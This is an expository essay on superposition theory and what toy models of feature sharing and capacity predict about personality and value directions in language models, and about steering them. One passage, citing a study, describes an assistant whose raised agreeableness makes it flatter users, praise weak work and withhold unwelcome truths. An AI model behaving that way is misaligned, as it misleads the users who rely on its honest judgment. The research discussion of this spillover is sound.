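# What superposition theory predicts about interference between personality and value features

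## Features, personality traits and the problem of editing one alone

According to superposition theory, a neural network can store more properties of a text than it has dimensions by letting the properties share dimensions. This sharing causes interference, which means that measuring one property also picks up traces of others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* using very small artificial networks, and researchers now apply it to trained language models.

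Developers and researchers deliberately alter the personality and values of language models, for instance to make a chatbot warmer or more cautious, and they usually want to change one trait without affecting the others. If traits share space inside the model, changing one may also change the rest. It is hard to predict from superposition theory whether traits do share space, because the theory was developed for properties that are rarely active, such as a mention of a particular famous person, while a personality affects almost everything a model writes.

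### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations, usually a few thousand of them. This list is an activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the text the model is writing, that the network represents internally. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text. The number might indicate whether the text is a question, has positive sentiment, or is about dogs. Elhage and colleagues note that a definition admitting any function of the input cannot distinguish "cat" and "car", which seem to be features, from "cat plus car",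 which seems to be a mixture of the two. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

In the linear picture, each feature has a direction in the space of activations. Write W₁ for the direction of the first feature and x₁ for how active it is, and so on for the others. The activation vector h is then a sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

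When a text is both a question and about dogs, the network adds the vectors for those two features to get h.

A later part of the network has to recover the separate amounts from this sum. The simplest way is to take a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If all the feature directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the dot product of h with W₁ is exactly x₁, because every other term contributes zero.

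Elhage and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis about networks. Their main argument is that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so if a feature has a direction, a layer can pick it out in a single step. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. The strong form has counterexamples. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which requires a plane rather than a line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong form as "almost certainly false", while granting that directions approximate some features well. Hardly any finding could refute the weak form, however, and Lee and colleagues conclude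 that the claim has definite content only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Finding a good direction for sentiment in one model is therefore poor evidence that agreeableness has a direction in another. Superposition theory can predict something about a trait only to the extent that a direction approximates that trait.

### Three directions in a plane

A plane has room for two directions at right angles. Superposition begins when a network stores a third. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use the features "rock", "paper" and "scissors", which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart:

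- rock = (1/2, √3/2)
- paper = (1/2, −√3/2)
- scissors = (−1, 0)

The dot product of any two of the rock, paper and scissors directions is −1/2. If only rock is active, with strength 1, its readout is correctly 1, but the readouts for paper and scissors are each −1/2 when they should be 0. Negative errors like these do little harm, because many networks contain a step that turns negative numbers into zero. If the paper direction is instead 60 degrees from rock, their dot product is +1/2, and a text with only rock gives a reading of 1/2 for paper. As Elhage and colleagues put it, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating."

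Interference is worse when several features are active together. In the even triangle, if rock and paper both have strength 1, each reads as 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, half its true value. If scissors also has strength 1, the three arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

Real networks have many more dimensions than a plane. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space of a few thousand dimensions can hold an enormous number of features with only slight overlap between any two. These overlaps still add up if many features are active at once.

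Garg and colleagues note that overlap between two directions does not by itself produce an error, because a network may read a feature along a different direction from the one in which it stores it. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the readout for cat is at right angles to happy and the readout for happy is at right angles to cat, so both readings are exact. This works because there are two features and two dimensions. It fails with three features in two dimensions, such as rock, paper and scissors. A perfect readout for rock would have to be at right angles to both paper and scissors, and in a plane only a vector of length zero meets that condition. When there are more features than dimensions, some interference must remain.

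How much harm the interference does depends first on density, the share of inputs on which a feature is active. Features with low density are called sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most are not part of a clause about music. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a hundred coincide on one token in ten thousand, while two that are each active on half of all tokens coincide on a quarter of them. The harm also depends on importance, which is how much the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rises when the network represents the feature badly. A detector for floppy ears matters a good deal to a network whose main job is to tell dog breeds apart, and very little to most others. The toy model's loss defines the tradeoff between density and importance exactly.

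### Traits and values as candidate features

Psychologists most often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five, which people have to varying degrees. The quoted phrases below complete the sentence "I am someone who…" in the questionnaire used in *Change in five-factor model personality traits*.

- Openness is curiosity, imagination and readiness for new ideas ("is complex, a deep thinker").
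- Conscientiousness is self-discipline, planning and respect for rules ("is systematic, likes keeping things in order").
- Extraversion is sociability, energy and assertiveness ("is outgoing, sociable").
- Agreeableness is the wish for harmonious and cooperative relations with others ("is compassionate, has a soft heart").
- Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, low mood and emotional instability ("worries a lot").

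A review of such questionnaires, *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, traces the list to studies of the words that languages have for describing people and to factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that rise and fall together. The five traits therefore summarise what goes together in people, which doesn't guarantee that a language model devotes one direction to each. "Agreeableness" could be a mixture, like "cat plus car", with trust, sympathy and dislike of conflict as the underlying features.

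The usual scheme for values, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, arranges ten basic values, among them security, power and benevolence, in a circle (Schwartz, 2022). Neighbouring values express related motives, so one act can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and concern for others is opposite self-enhancement. A refined version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

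To find a trait or value inside a model, researchers commonly average the model's activations on texts that express it and subtract the average on texts that do not. The result, called a trait direction or value direction, is an estimate that also includes whatever else differed between the two sets of texts. If the agreeable examples were also longer or more cheerful, the direction reflects length and cheerfulness as well as agreeableness.

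### Two kinds of edit, and spillover

With a direction in hand, one can add it to the activations while the model writes. This is activation steering. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give the formula, which apart from a scaling factor is

h′ = h + αv

where v is the trait direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. They apply it at one layer and at every token. The weights, the fixed numbers that training has set, stay as they were, and the edit ends when one stops adding v.

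The other kind of edit changes the weights, usually by further training all of them or a small added set called an adapter. *WAQS* (2026) lists methods that need no further training. One removes a chosen direction from every weight matrix that could write to it, another adds or subtracts the difference in weights between two versions of a model, and a third overwrites the weights behind a particular fact. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of edit and points out that further training of the whole model is hard to reverse.

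Steering vectors and trained adapters can target the same trait or value. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, present both trait directions and trained modules as ways to raise or lower each of the Big Five on a scale from 0 to 100. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compute a steering vector and train an adapter for each of Schwartz's 19 values. Both methods affect the text only by changing activations, but an adapter has no direction stated in advance, so one has to measure the features to find out which ones it has moved.

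Spillover is a change in a trait or value that the edit was not meant to affect. Suppose a developer raises agreeableness to make an assistant kinder, and the assistant also starts to flatter users, praising weak essays and giving way when a user insists on a mistake. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, explain why this might happen. Psychologists associate high agreeableness with avoiding conflict, prioritizing social harmony and compromising on one's own position. An assistant with those habits will tend to confirm what users believe and withhold unwelcome truths. Shah and colleagues set their characters' personalities through prompts and did not edit the model's internals, so their argument rests on the habits associated with agreeableness and does not depend on the model having too few dimensions for its features.

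### Should a disposition be in superposition at all?

Superposition causes little interference when features are rarely active, but a disposition does not seem rare. A cautious writer is cautious in emails, recipes and legal advice, and a model that imitates such a writer seems to need that information at nearly every token. Elhage and colleagues make sparsity one of the main assumptions in their artificial data. Garg and colleagues likewise assume that any given text expresses only a small fraction of all possible concepts.

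Applied literally to traits, superposition theory predicts that they should tend not to share dimensions with other features. Sharing a dimension does more harm when a feature is active most of the time and matters for prediction, so training should tend to give such a feature a dedicated dimension, a direction at right angles to all the others. Five traits or 19 values would fit easily into a few thousand dimensions, even alongside a vast number of other features. An edit along a dedicated dimension would leave every other reading at that layer unchanged. If raising agreeableness still increased flattery, the cause would have to be something other than a lack of dimensions.

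Another possible reason for the overlap is that the model learned it from its data. If agreeable people in the training text often flatter, a network may give the two features similar directions because the traits occur together, however many dimensions it has. Ivanov and colleagues make a related distinction between incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, and structural interference, where the sharing reflects a real relation between them. For traits, the corresponding terms are packing overlap, which exists only because features outnumber dimensions, and correlational overlap, which a model learns because features occur together. More dimensions should relieve packing overlap, but there is no particular reason to expect them to remove correlational overlap.

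Dispositions may also be active less often than they seem. Schwartz holds that values transcend particular situations but influence action when they are relevant in the context. Poole and Jahanbakhsh build their method on that condition. Before editing, a separate model rates every value as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to the user's request, and the method makes no edit if all are irrelevant. A person may hold a value constantly while a model writing in that person's voice represents it only occasionally, and density measures how often the model represents it. For traits, it is unclear what "inactive" means, because a score of 50 out of 100 for extraversion is a moderate amount of the trait, whereas an inactive feature in the toy model has the value zero.

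Even if a feature had its own dimension, editing it could still change other traits. A later layer may use agreeableness as one input in determining whether the model praises the user's essay. Raising agreeableness would then also raise flattery, even though the two directions don't overlap.

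## How rarity and importance decide whether features share a dimension

The expectation that a dense and important feature will get its own dimension comes from experiments on very small networks. Nobody can list all the features in a language model, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own features, trained a network to store them in fewer dimensions than there were features, and looked at which ones it stored and in which directions.

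### The toy model

Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is active with probability p, called its density. An active feature takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an inactive feature is zero. In most of the experiments, all features have the same density and are active independently of one another. The features do not stand for anything.

The network compresses the list x into a hidden layer with only m dimensions, fewer than n, and then has to reproduce the list:

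h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The first line is the sum of feature vectors from the linear picture, with each feature's direction as a column Wᵢ of the matrix W. In the second line, Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature's direction, so the readout of each feature runs along the same direction that stores it. The bias b adds a constant to each readout, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. For a single feature i this comes to

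x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum over the other features is the interference. ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's vector.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the importance-weighted squared error, added up over inputs and features:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The experimenters choose the importance Iᵢ independently of density, so a rare feature can still matter a great deal when it occurs. If the network ignores a feature, the feature's vector has length zero and its readout is just the bias. The best bias is then the feature's average value, p/2.

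### Feature benefit and interference

Without the ReLU the model is linear. For that case Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result, in which the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum, feature benefit, falls as more features get a vector of length one. The second, interference, rises with any overlap between features, positive or negative. Take two equally important features and one dimension. If the network stores only the first feature, the loss is 1, all of it from the missing feature. If it stores both as an antipodal pair, in opposite directions on the line (W = [1, −1]), the first sum falls to zero but the interference is 2. Dropping a feature is therefore better than sharing the dimension. A linear network always stores only the m most important features, at right angles to each other, however rare the features are.

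With the ReLU, the damage depends on how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the inputs by that number:

L = (1−p)ⁿL₀ + p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ collects the loss on inputs with exactly k active features. L₀ only penalises positive biases. When features are rare, most of what remains is L₁, which for an active feature of value 1 is

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

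The ReLU now applies to the interference, so a negative reading for an inactive feature becomes zero, the correct value, as in the rock, paper and scissors example. Negative interference therefore adds no loss as long as only one feature is active. In the one-dimensional example, the antipodal pair now has zero loss, while dropping a feature still adds a loss of 1.

This stops working when both features are active. If the first has value 0.8 and the second 0.5, h is 0.3 and the readouts are 0.3 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.5, the smaller of the two values. If the values are equal, the two features cancel completely.

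Inputs with two or more active features soon become common as density rises. With 20 independent features of density 0.01, about 91% of inputs with any active feature have only one. At density 0.2, 93% of all inputs have two or more. The trained networks partly limited the interference by arranging features in small groups, such as pairs or triangles, with each group at right angles to the rest, so that an active feature could interfere with only one or two others.

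A bias can make small positive overlaps harmless too. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane form a pentagon, in which neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so one feature at full strength gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31. A negative bias lowers every reading and can push the false ones below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Longer vectors can make up for the drop in the correct reading. But with that correction, removing the false readings completely would take a bias of about −0.45, and the network would then output zero for any feature with a value below 0.31. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained had only a slight negative bias.

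### Ignored, shared or dedicated

Two measurements show whether a trained network represents a feature and whether that feature shares its dimension with others. The first is the length of the feature's vector, which is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. The second is the total squared overlap of the other features' vectors with the feature's direction. An overlap of 0 means the feature has a dedicated dimension, while an overlap of 1 or more means some group of other features can activate its readout as strongly as the feature itself can.

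With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, all three outcomes appeared as density fell. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and ignored the other three. At density 0.2, it represented the four most important as two antipodal pairs and still ignored the fifth. At density 0.1, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

A larger run had 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last was roughly a thousandth as important as the first. The linear network stored only the five most important features at every density. The ReLU network did the same when features were always active. As density fell, it began to store more features than it had dimensions. It first put less important features in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept their dedicated dimensions.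 All the features shared dimensions only when they were very rare, and by then the network also had positive overlaps and negative biases. Elhage and colleagues got essentially the same result with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a rebuild of the model with 32 features, eight dimensions and a density of 0.05. The network represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other ten. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that networks with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions dropped most features at densities of 0.3 and above and kept all of them at 0.02 and below.

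A trait that is both dense and important would be among the last to share a dimension, judging by the order in which features began sharing in the 20-feature run.

To see how abrupt the change is, Elhage and colleagues studied networks with two features and only one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the density of both from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has three regions: the network does not represent the second feature, the two features share the dimension, or the second feature has it to itself. The borders between these regions are mostly sharp. The researchers also computed the loss of each arrangement directly. These losses change smoothly with density and importance, but where two of the loss curves cross,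 a different arrangement becomes the best one, and the second feature's vector jumps from absent to fully present or from shared to dedicated. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

### Two features in one dimension, worked out

We can use the definitions above to calculate where these borders lie. Let both features have density p, and let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I.

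With an antipodal pair and zero bias, the network makes an error only when both features are active, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. Both readouts are then wrong by the smaller of the two values. For two independent values between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one is 1/6 on average. The expected loss is therefore

sharing: p²(1 + I)/6

If the first feature has the dimension to itself, its readout is exact and the whole loss comes from the second. The best constant guess for the second feature is its average, p/2, and the remaining error is its variance. Its average square is p/3, and subtracting the square of the average gives

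dedicating to feature 1: I(p/3 − p²/4)

Dedicating the dimension to feature 2 costs the same without the factor I, because the error then falls on a feature of importance 1.

At equal importance, sharing is cheaper when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means that p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. When I is above 1, the best alternative to sharing is to keep the second feature and drop the first. Sharing then wins only if

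p < 4/(5 + 2I)

For I below 1 the same limits hold with the features exchanged, since only the ratio of the two importances matters.

| Importance of one feature relative to the other | Sharing is cheaper below this density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Rarity favors sharing a dimension because the loss from sharing grows with p², where p is the probability that a feature is active, while the loss from dropping a feature grows roughly with p. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use this to show that a network with many rare, independent features always does better by sharing at least one dimension. Their general formulas for the two losses reduce to these when features are equally important and their values lie between 0 and 1.

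The exact limits should not be taken too seriously, because they change with the model's assumptions. If the antipodal pair also gets its best bias, which is small and positive, the limit at equal importance rises from 0.57 to about 0.63. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a version in which features are either on or off. There, sharing gives a loss of 2p² and dropping a feature gives a loss of p, so the limit is 1/2. If the network can output the dropped feature's average value, the loss from dropping it falls to p − p² and the limit falls to 1/3. In all these variations, very rare features should share, and features active on most inputs should not share with each other.

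It is less clear what replaces sharing at high density. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found an arrangement they had not considered. When both features are dense and important, both weights can be near 1/√2 with the same sign, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each one. At equal importance, this "confused feature" solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. A dedicated dimension with the best constant guess for the other feature has the same loss, so both solutions have a lower loss than the antipodal pair when p is above 4/7. The network may therefore blend two dense features into one when it lacks dimensions for both, even if they are statistically independent. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another, which explains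 a blurred area in the diagram.

### A dense feature among rare ones

A trait would seldom compete for space only with other traits. Most features in a language model are probably rare, so the more relevant case is one dense feature and one rare one. The same calculation covers it. Let the first feature have density p and importance 1, and the second a much smaller density q and importance I. Sharing now costs pq(1 + I)/6, because errors still occur only when both are active, and dropping the rare feature costs about Iq/3. The factor q cancels, and sharing is cheaper when

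p < 2I/(1 + I)

If the rare feature is as important as the dense one when it occurs (I = 1), the limit is 1, so sharing beats dropping the rare feature even if the dense one is active nearly all the time. If the rare feature is a tenth as important, it should share only if the dense one is active on less than about 18% of inputs. A dense feature therefore gets a dedicated dimension only if it is also clearly more important than the features that might share with it.

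With more than one dimension, the dense feature can have one to itself while the rare features share another. Two rare features that share a dimension cause errors on a fraction q² of inputs, far less than the pq for a dense feature and a rare one. Elhage and colleagues considered this kind of arrangement for three features in two dimensions, where one feature can have its own dimension if the other two form an antipodal pair.

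*Toy Models of Superposition* also tests what happens when one feature's density differs from its neighbours'. Five equally important features, each with density 0.05, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature was made denser, the other four directions moved away from it, which reduced the false readings from its nearest neighbours; they moved closer when it was made rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the point where the loss curves of the two shapes cross, the network switched from the pentagon to two antipodal pairs and no longer represented the rare feature.

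Many training runs got stuck in the worse arrangement of features, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. A real model gets one training run, so its features may not be in the arrangement with the lowest loss.

In the original experiments, the pentagon is the closest case to a trait among ordinary features, and its denser feature got more room but not its own dimension. Guo and colleagues found the same tendency in a network with 10,000 features. More frequent features took up more of the available dimensions and suffered less interference, and the rarest features were the last to appear as the hidden layer grew wider. However, the features in these experiments were active far less often than one would expect of a disposition. In the run that Guo and colleagues used to show the effect of frequency, an average input had ten active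 features, and by their frequency formula even the most frequent feature was active on only about one input in 200. If a model represents a trait on half of all tokens, these experiments indicate the direction of the effect but hardly its size.

### What later work kept and what it revised

Later work supports the central claim that rarity makes sharing worthwhile. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved a version of it for a nearly identical network with equally important features, no bias, and an odd power such as the cube in place of the ReLU. With d hidden dimensions and the cube, features at right angles reduce the loss by an amount proportional to pd. Features with overlapping directions can reduce it by an amount proportional to pd³ if there are enough features and p is below roughly 1/d³. Above that density,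 their upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the proof establishes little about features that are often active.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also provide some evidence about dense inputs in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They estimated how many features a network represents per neuron, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many rarely active parts. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, they found no more effective features than neurons, even after compressing the networks. They think this is probably because the inputs to such tasks are not sparse. This explanation fits the toy model, but they did not test it by varying the sparsity of those inputs.

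An abrupt change for one feature can be part of a gradual change across the whole network. In Guo and colleagues' large networks, features fell into two clear groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors of length near zero, even when all features were equally frequent and equally important. As the hidden layer got wider, the share of features in the first group grew gradually until it reached 100%. The width needed to represent every feature grew almost in proportion to the number of features active at once.

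Factors other than density and importance also matter. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights during training, in a toy model with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. Smaller weight decay produced stronger superposition, and this held for differently skewed frequencies. Elimadi found that adversarial training, which includes inputs altered to cause errors, made networks drop more features than ordinary training at the same density. In one experiment, he gave 70 of the 100 features very small values. At densities of about 0.1, adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, while ordinary training kept every feature. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the original diagrams, reported that they look quite different with other activation functions at the output.

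Shi and colleagues conclude that readers should interpret the borders in the diagrams in light of the feature distribution, activation function and training objective that produced them. They add that the diagrams show the solutions training reached, which may not be the best possible ones. They also describe a related model with a different loss, in which whether a feature shares a dimension depends on its kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare, large values, rather than on density itself.

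Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected real networks to show superposition and to have both neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less confident about the geometry, including the pentagons, and suspected that it was at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model. The toy network only has to copy its input through a narrow layer, whereas a language model has to predict text and can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it.

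Applying the diagram to agreeableness would also require knowing its density in a given model and its importance for predicting text, neither of which anyone set by hand. Elhage and colleagues listed how to estimate such quantities for real models among their open questions. They suggested training models of different sizes and inferring the quantities from how the loss and neuron sparsity change.

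## A threshold for sharing: the capacity account

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) derived an exact condition for when features should share dimensions. They studied a small network that computes with its features, whereas the model of Elhage and colleagues stores them. The condition depends on a feature's kurtosis rather than its density, so it applies even to a feature that is always active and gives a prediction for personality traits.

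### Computing with too few neurons

The network has to square each feature, multiply the square by the feature's importance v, and add up the results:

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + v₃x₃² + …

There are N features but only D neurons, with D smaller than N. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the total over all neurons plus a constant. With N neurons, each feature could have its own and the answer would be exact. With fewer, some neurons must serve several features or some features must go unused. A neuron that serves two features produces

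(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The first two terms are useful. The third is an error, because the correct answer contains no product of different features. This product is zero unless both features are active, so the error again does less damage when features are rarely active. But this network has no ReLU to remove negative interference, and on average a negative overlap does as much harm as a positive one.

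### Capacity

The direction Wᵢ of feature i is now the list of its weights to the D neurons. Scherlis and colleagues define the feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it receives, as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. If Wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, only the feature's own term remains and the capacity is 1. Overlap with other features makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. A feature that the network does not represent has capacity 0. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and rock, paper and scissors each have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Shi and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that capacity is the same quantity Elhage and colleagues had called "feature dimensionality".

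If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity is also the squared correlation between the feature and the readout along its direction. Shi and colleagues caution that capacity describes only the geometry of the directions, so a high capacity does not show that later layers use the feature.

The capacities of all N features add up to at most D. The proof uses the table of all dot products between features, with one row per feature and each row scaled to length one. Cᵢ is the square of the i-th entry in row i. All the rows lie in a subspace with at most D dimensions, because the feature vectors have D dimensions. Since row i has length one, its i-th entry is at most the length of the projection of the i-th coordinate unit vector onto this subspace, so Cᵢ is at most the square of that length. The squared lengths of all N projections add up to the dimension of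 the subspace, which is at most D.

The capacities of rock, paper and scissors add up to the limit, since three times 2/3 is 2. Other arrangements leave some capacity unused. For example, three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 90 degrees have capacities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.57, which add up to 1.87.

### Equal marginal benefit

If extra capacity never makes the loss worse, the best network uses all D dimensions and must divide them among the features. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when that feature gets a little more capacity. If two features each have part of a dimension and one has a higher marginal benefit, moving a little capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. So at the best allocation, all features with partial capacity have the same marginal benefit. An ignored feature has a marginal benefit no higher than this common level, even for its first bit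 of capacity. A feature with a full dimension has a marginal benefit at least as high as the common level, even for its last bit.

Whether features share a dimension depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If the benefit falls, splitting a dimension between two similar features can be better than giving it all to one. If it rises, the feature with more capacity gains more from the next increase, so the best allocation gives each of the similar features either a full dimension or none.

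### Why the limit is a kurtosis of 3

Scherlis and colleagues assume that the features are independent and all have the same distribution, with an average of zero and a variance of one. The expected loss is then

E[L] = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where k, the average of x⁴, is the kurtosis. The first sum is the error in the squares that the network should compute. Its weight is k − 1 because that is the variance of x². The second sum comes from the unwanted products, and its weight doesn't depend on k, because for independent features with variance one the average of xᵢ²xⱼ² is always 1. A higher kurtosis thus makes it more important to represent every feature while leaving the cost of interference the same.

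We can find the threshold using one neuron and two features that both have importance 1 and kurtosis k. If the neuron serves only one feature, the loss is k − 1. If it serves both equally, the best squared weight is (k − 1)/(k + 1) and the loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Sharing gives a lower loss exactly when k is above 3. At a kurtosis of 9, for example, sharing gives a loss of 3.2 and a dedicated neuron gives 8.

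For any number of features, write nᵢ for the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖². The denominator in the definition of capacity equals nᵢ²/Cᵢ, so the loss becomes a sum with one separate term per feature:

E[L] = Σᵢ [(k − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² − 2nᵢ² + 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ]

The marginal benefit of capacity is 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)². Choosing the best length for each capacity gives

nᵢ/Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

The right-hand side falls as capacity grows when k is above 3, which means diminishing returns. It rises when k is below 3 and stays at vᵢ when k is exactly 3.

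Let λ be the value of nᵢ/Cᵢ that all partially represented features have in common. It depends on how many features compete for the D dimensions and how important they are. For k above 3, the ratio falls from (k − 1)vᵢ/2 at zero capacity to vᵢ at full capacity. A feature therefore shares only if λ lies between these two values, or equivalently if

2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ

The best network gives no capacity to features below this range and a full dimension to each feature above it. Inside the range, capacity rises linearly with importance. When k is 3 or less, there is no such range, and the D most important features get a dimension each. The only exception is when k is exactly 3, where equally important features can divide the space in any way without changing the loss.

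In a network with three neurons and six features with a kurtosis of 18, five of which have an importance of 1, the sixth feature shares dimensions with the others if its importance is between about 0.18 and 2.1. Raising the kurtosis widens this range, but a feature 2.5 times as important as the others always gets its own dimension in this network, however rare the features are. In general, that limit is (N − 1)/(D − 1) for N features and D neurons, so it is higher when there are many features and few dimensions.

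### The kurtosis of a disposition

For a feature that averages zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, so large values count much more than small ones. A feature that is always either +1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, because its size never varies. A feature that follows a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is active with probability p and zero otherwise, its kurtosis is that of its active values divided by p, so kurtosis rises as the feature becomes rarer.

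The formulas of Scherlis and colleagues can be applied to a personality trait, though they do not discuss personality themselves. Suppose a language model represents agreeableness as a number that is positive for text more agreeable than the average writer's, negative for less agreeable text, and zero where the trait is irrelevant. The table gives the results for three distributions of the trait's strength.

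| Strength when active | Kurtosis | Kurtosis if always active | Can share only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal and opposite values | 1/p | 1 | 1/3 |
| Uniform between two opposite limits | 1.8/p | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Bell-shaped | 3/p | 3 | 1 |

A trait that is active on half of all tokens would not share if it had only two strengths, but it could share if its strength followed a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. A trait that is always active and has a bell-shaped distribution is exactly at the limit and does not share, except in ties. This case is relevant because people's personality scores are often roughly bell-shaped, though a model's internal values may be distributed differently.

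The result also depends on measuring the trait relative to its average. A politeness feature that is either on or off, and is on for 95% of tokens, is very dense by the usual definition. After subtracting the average, it is close to zero on most tokens and strongly negative on the few impolite ones, which gives it a kurtosis of about 18. An on–off feature has a kurtosis above 3 if it is on less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79% of the time. A disposition that hardly ever varies could therefore meet the kurtosis condition, because the network only has to represent the rare exceptions.

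### A dense trait among rare features

The threshold of 3 assumes that all features have the same kurtosis. In a language model, a dense trait would mostly compete with rarer features. The formula for the loss still holds if each feature has its own kurtosis, with kᵢ in place of k. For two features and one neuron, one can then show that sharing can be best only if

(k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1) > 4

When the two features have equal kurtosis, this is the same threshold of 3, but a rare feature can make up for a dense feature's low kurtosis. Suppose the trait is always active with uniformly distributed strength, which gives it a kurtosis of 1.8, and the rare feature has a kurtosis of 18. They should share the neuron if the trait is between 2.5 and 8.5 times as important as the rare feature. Below that range the neuron should represent only the rare feature, and above it only the trait.

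This exception requires very few dimensions. With three or more, and any number of equally important high-kurtosis features to fill them, the same trait does best with either a full dimension or none. Any part of a dimension taken from the trait can be spread over the rare features, which hardly changes their marginal benefit, while the trait's own returns keep increasing. If the model's assumptions hold, a trait with a kurtosis clearly below 3 should therefore not share in a space of thousands of dimensions.

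### Comparison with the storage model

The two models give similar limits for sharing. For two equally important features with uniform strength, the limit is 0.57 in the storage model, or 0.63 with the best bias, and 0.6 in this section's model. For on–off features, the storage model's limit is 1/3 if the network can output the average of a dropped feature. This section's model has the same limit for features that take two opposite values. The agreement is partly luck, since features in the storage model are never negative and the two networks have different tasks. But it suggests that the limit for equally important features isn't specific to the ReLU.

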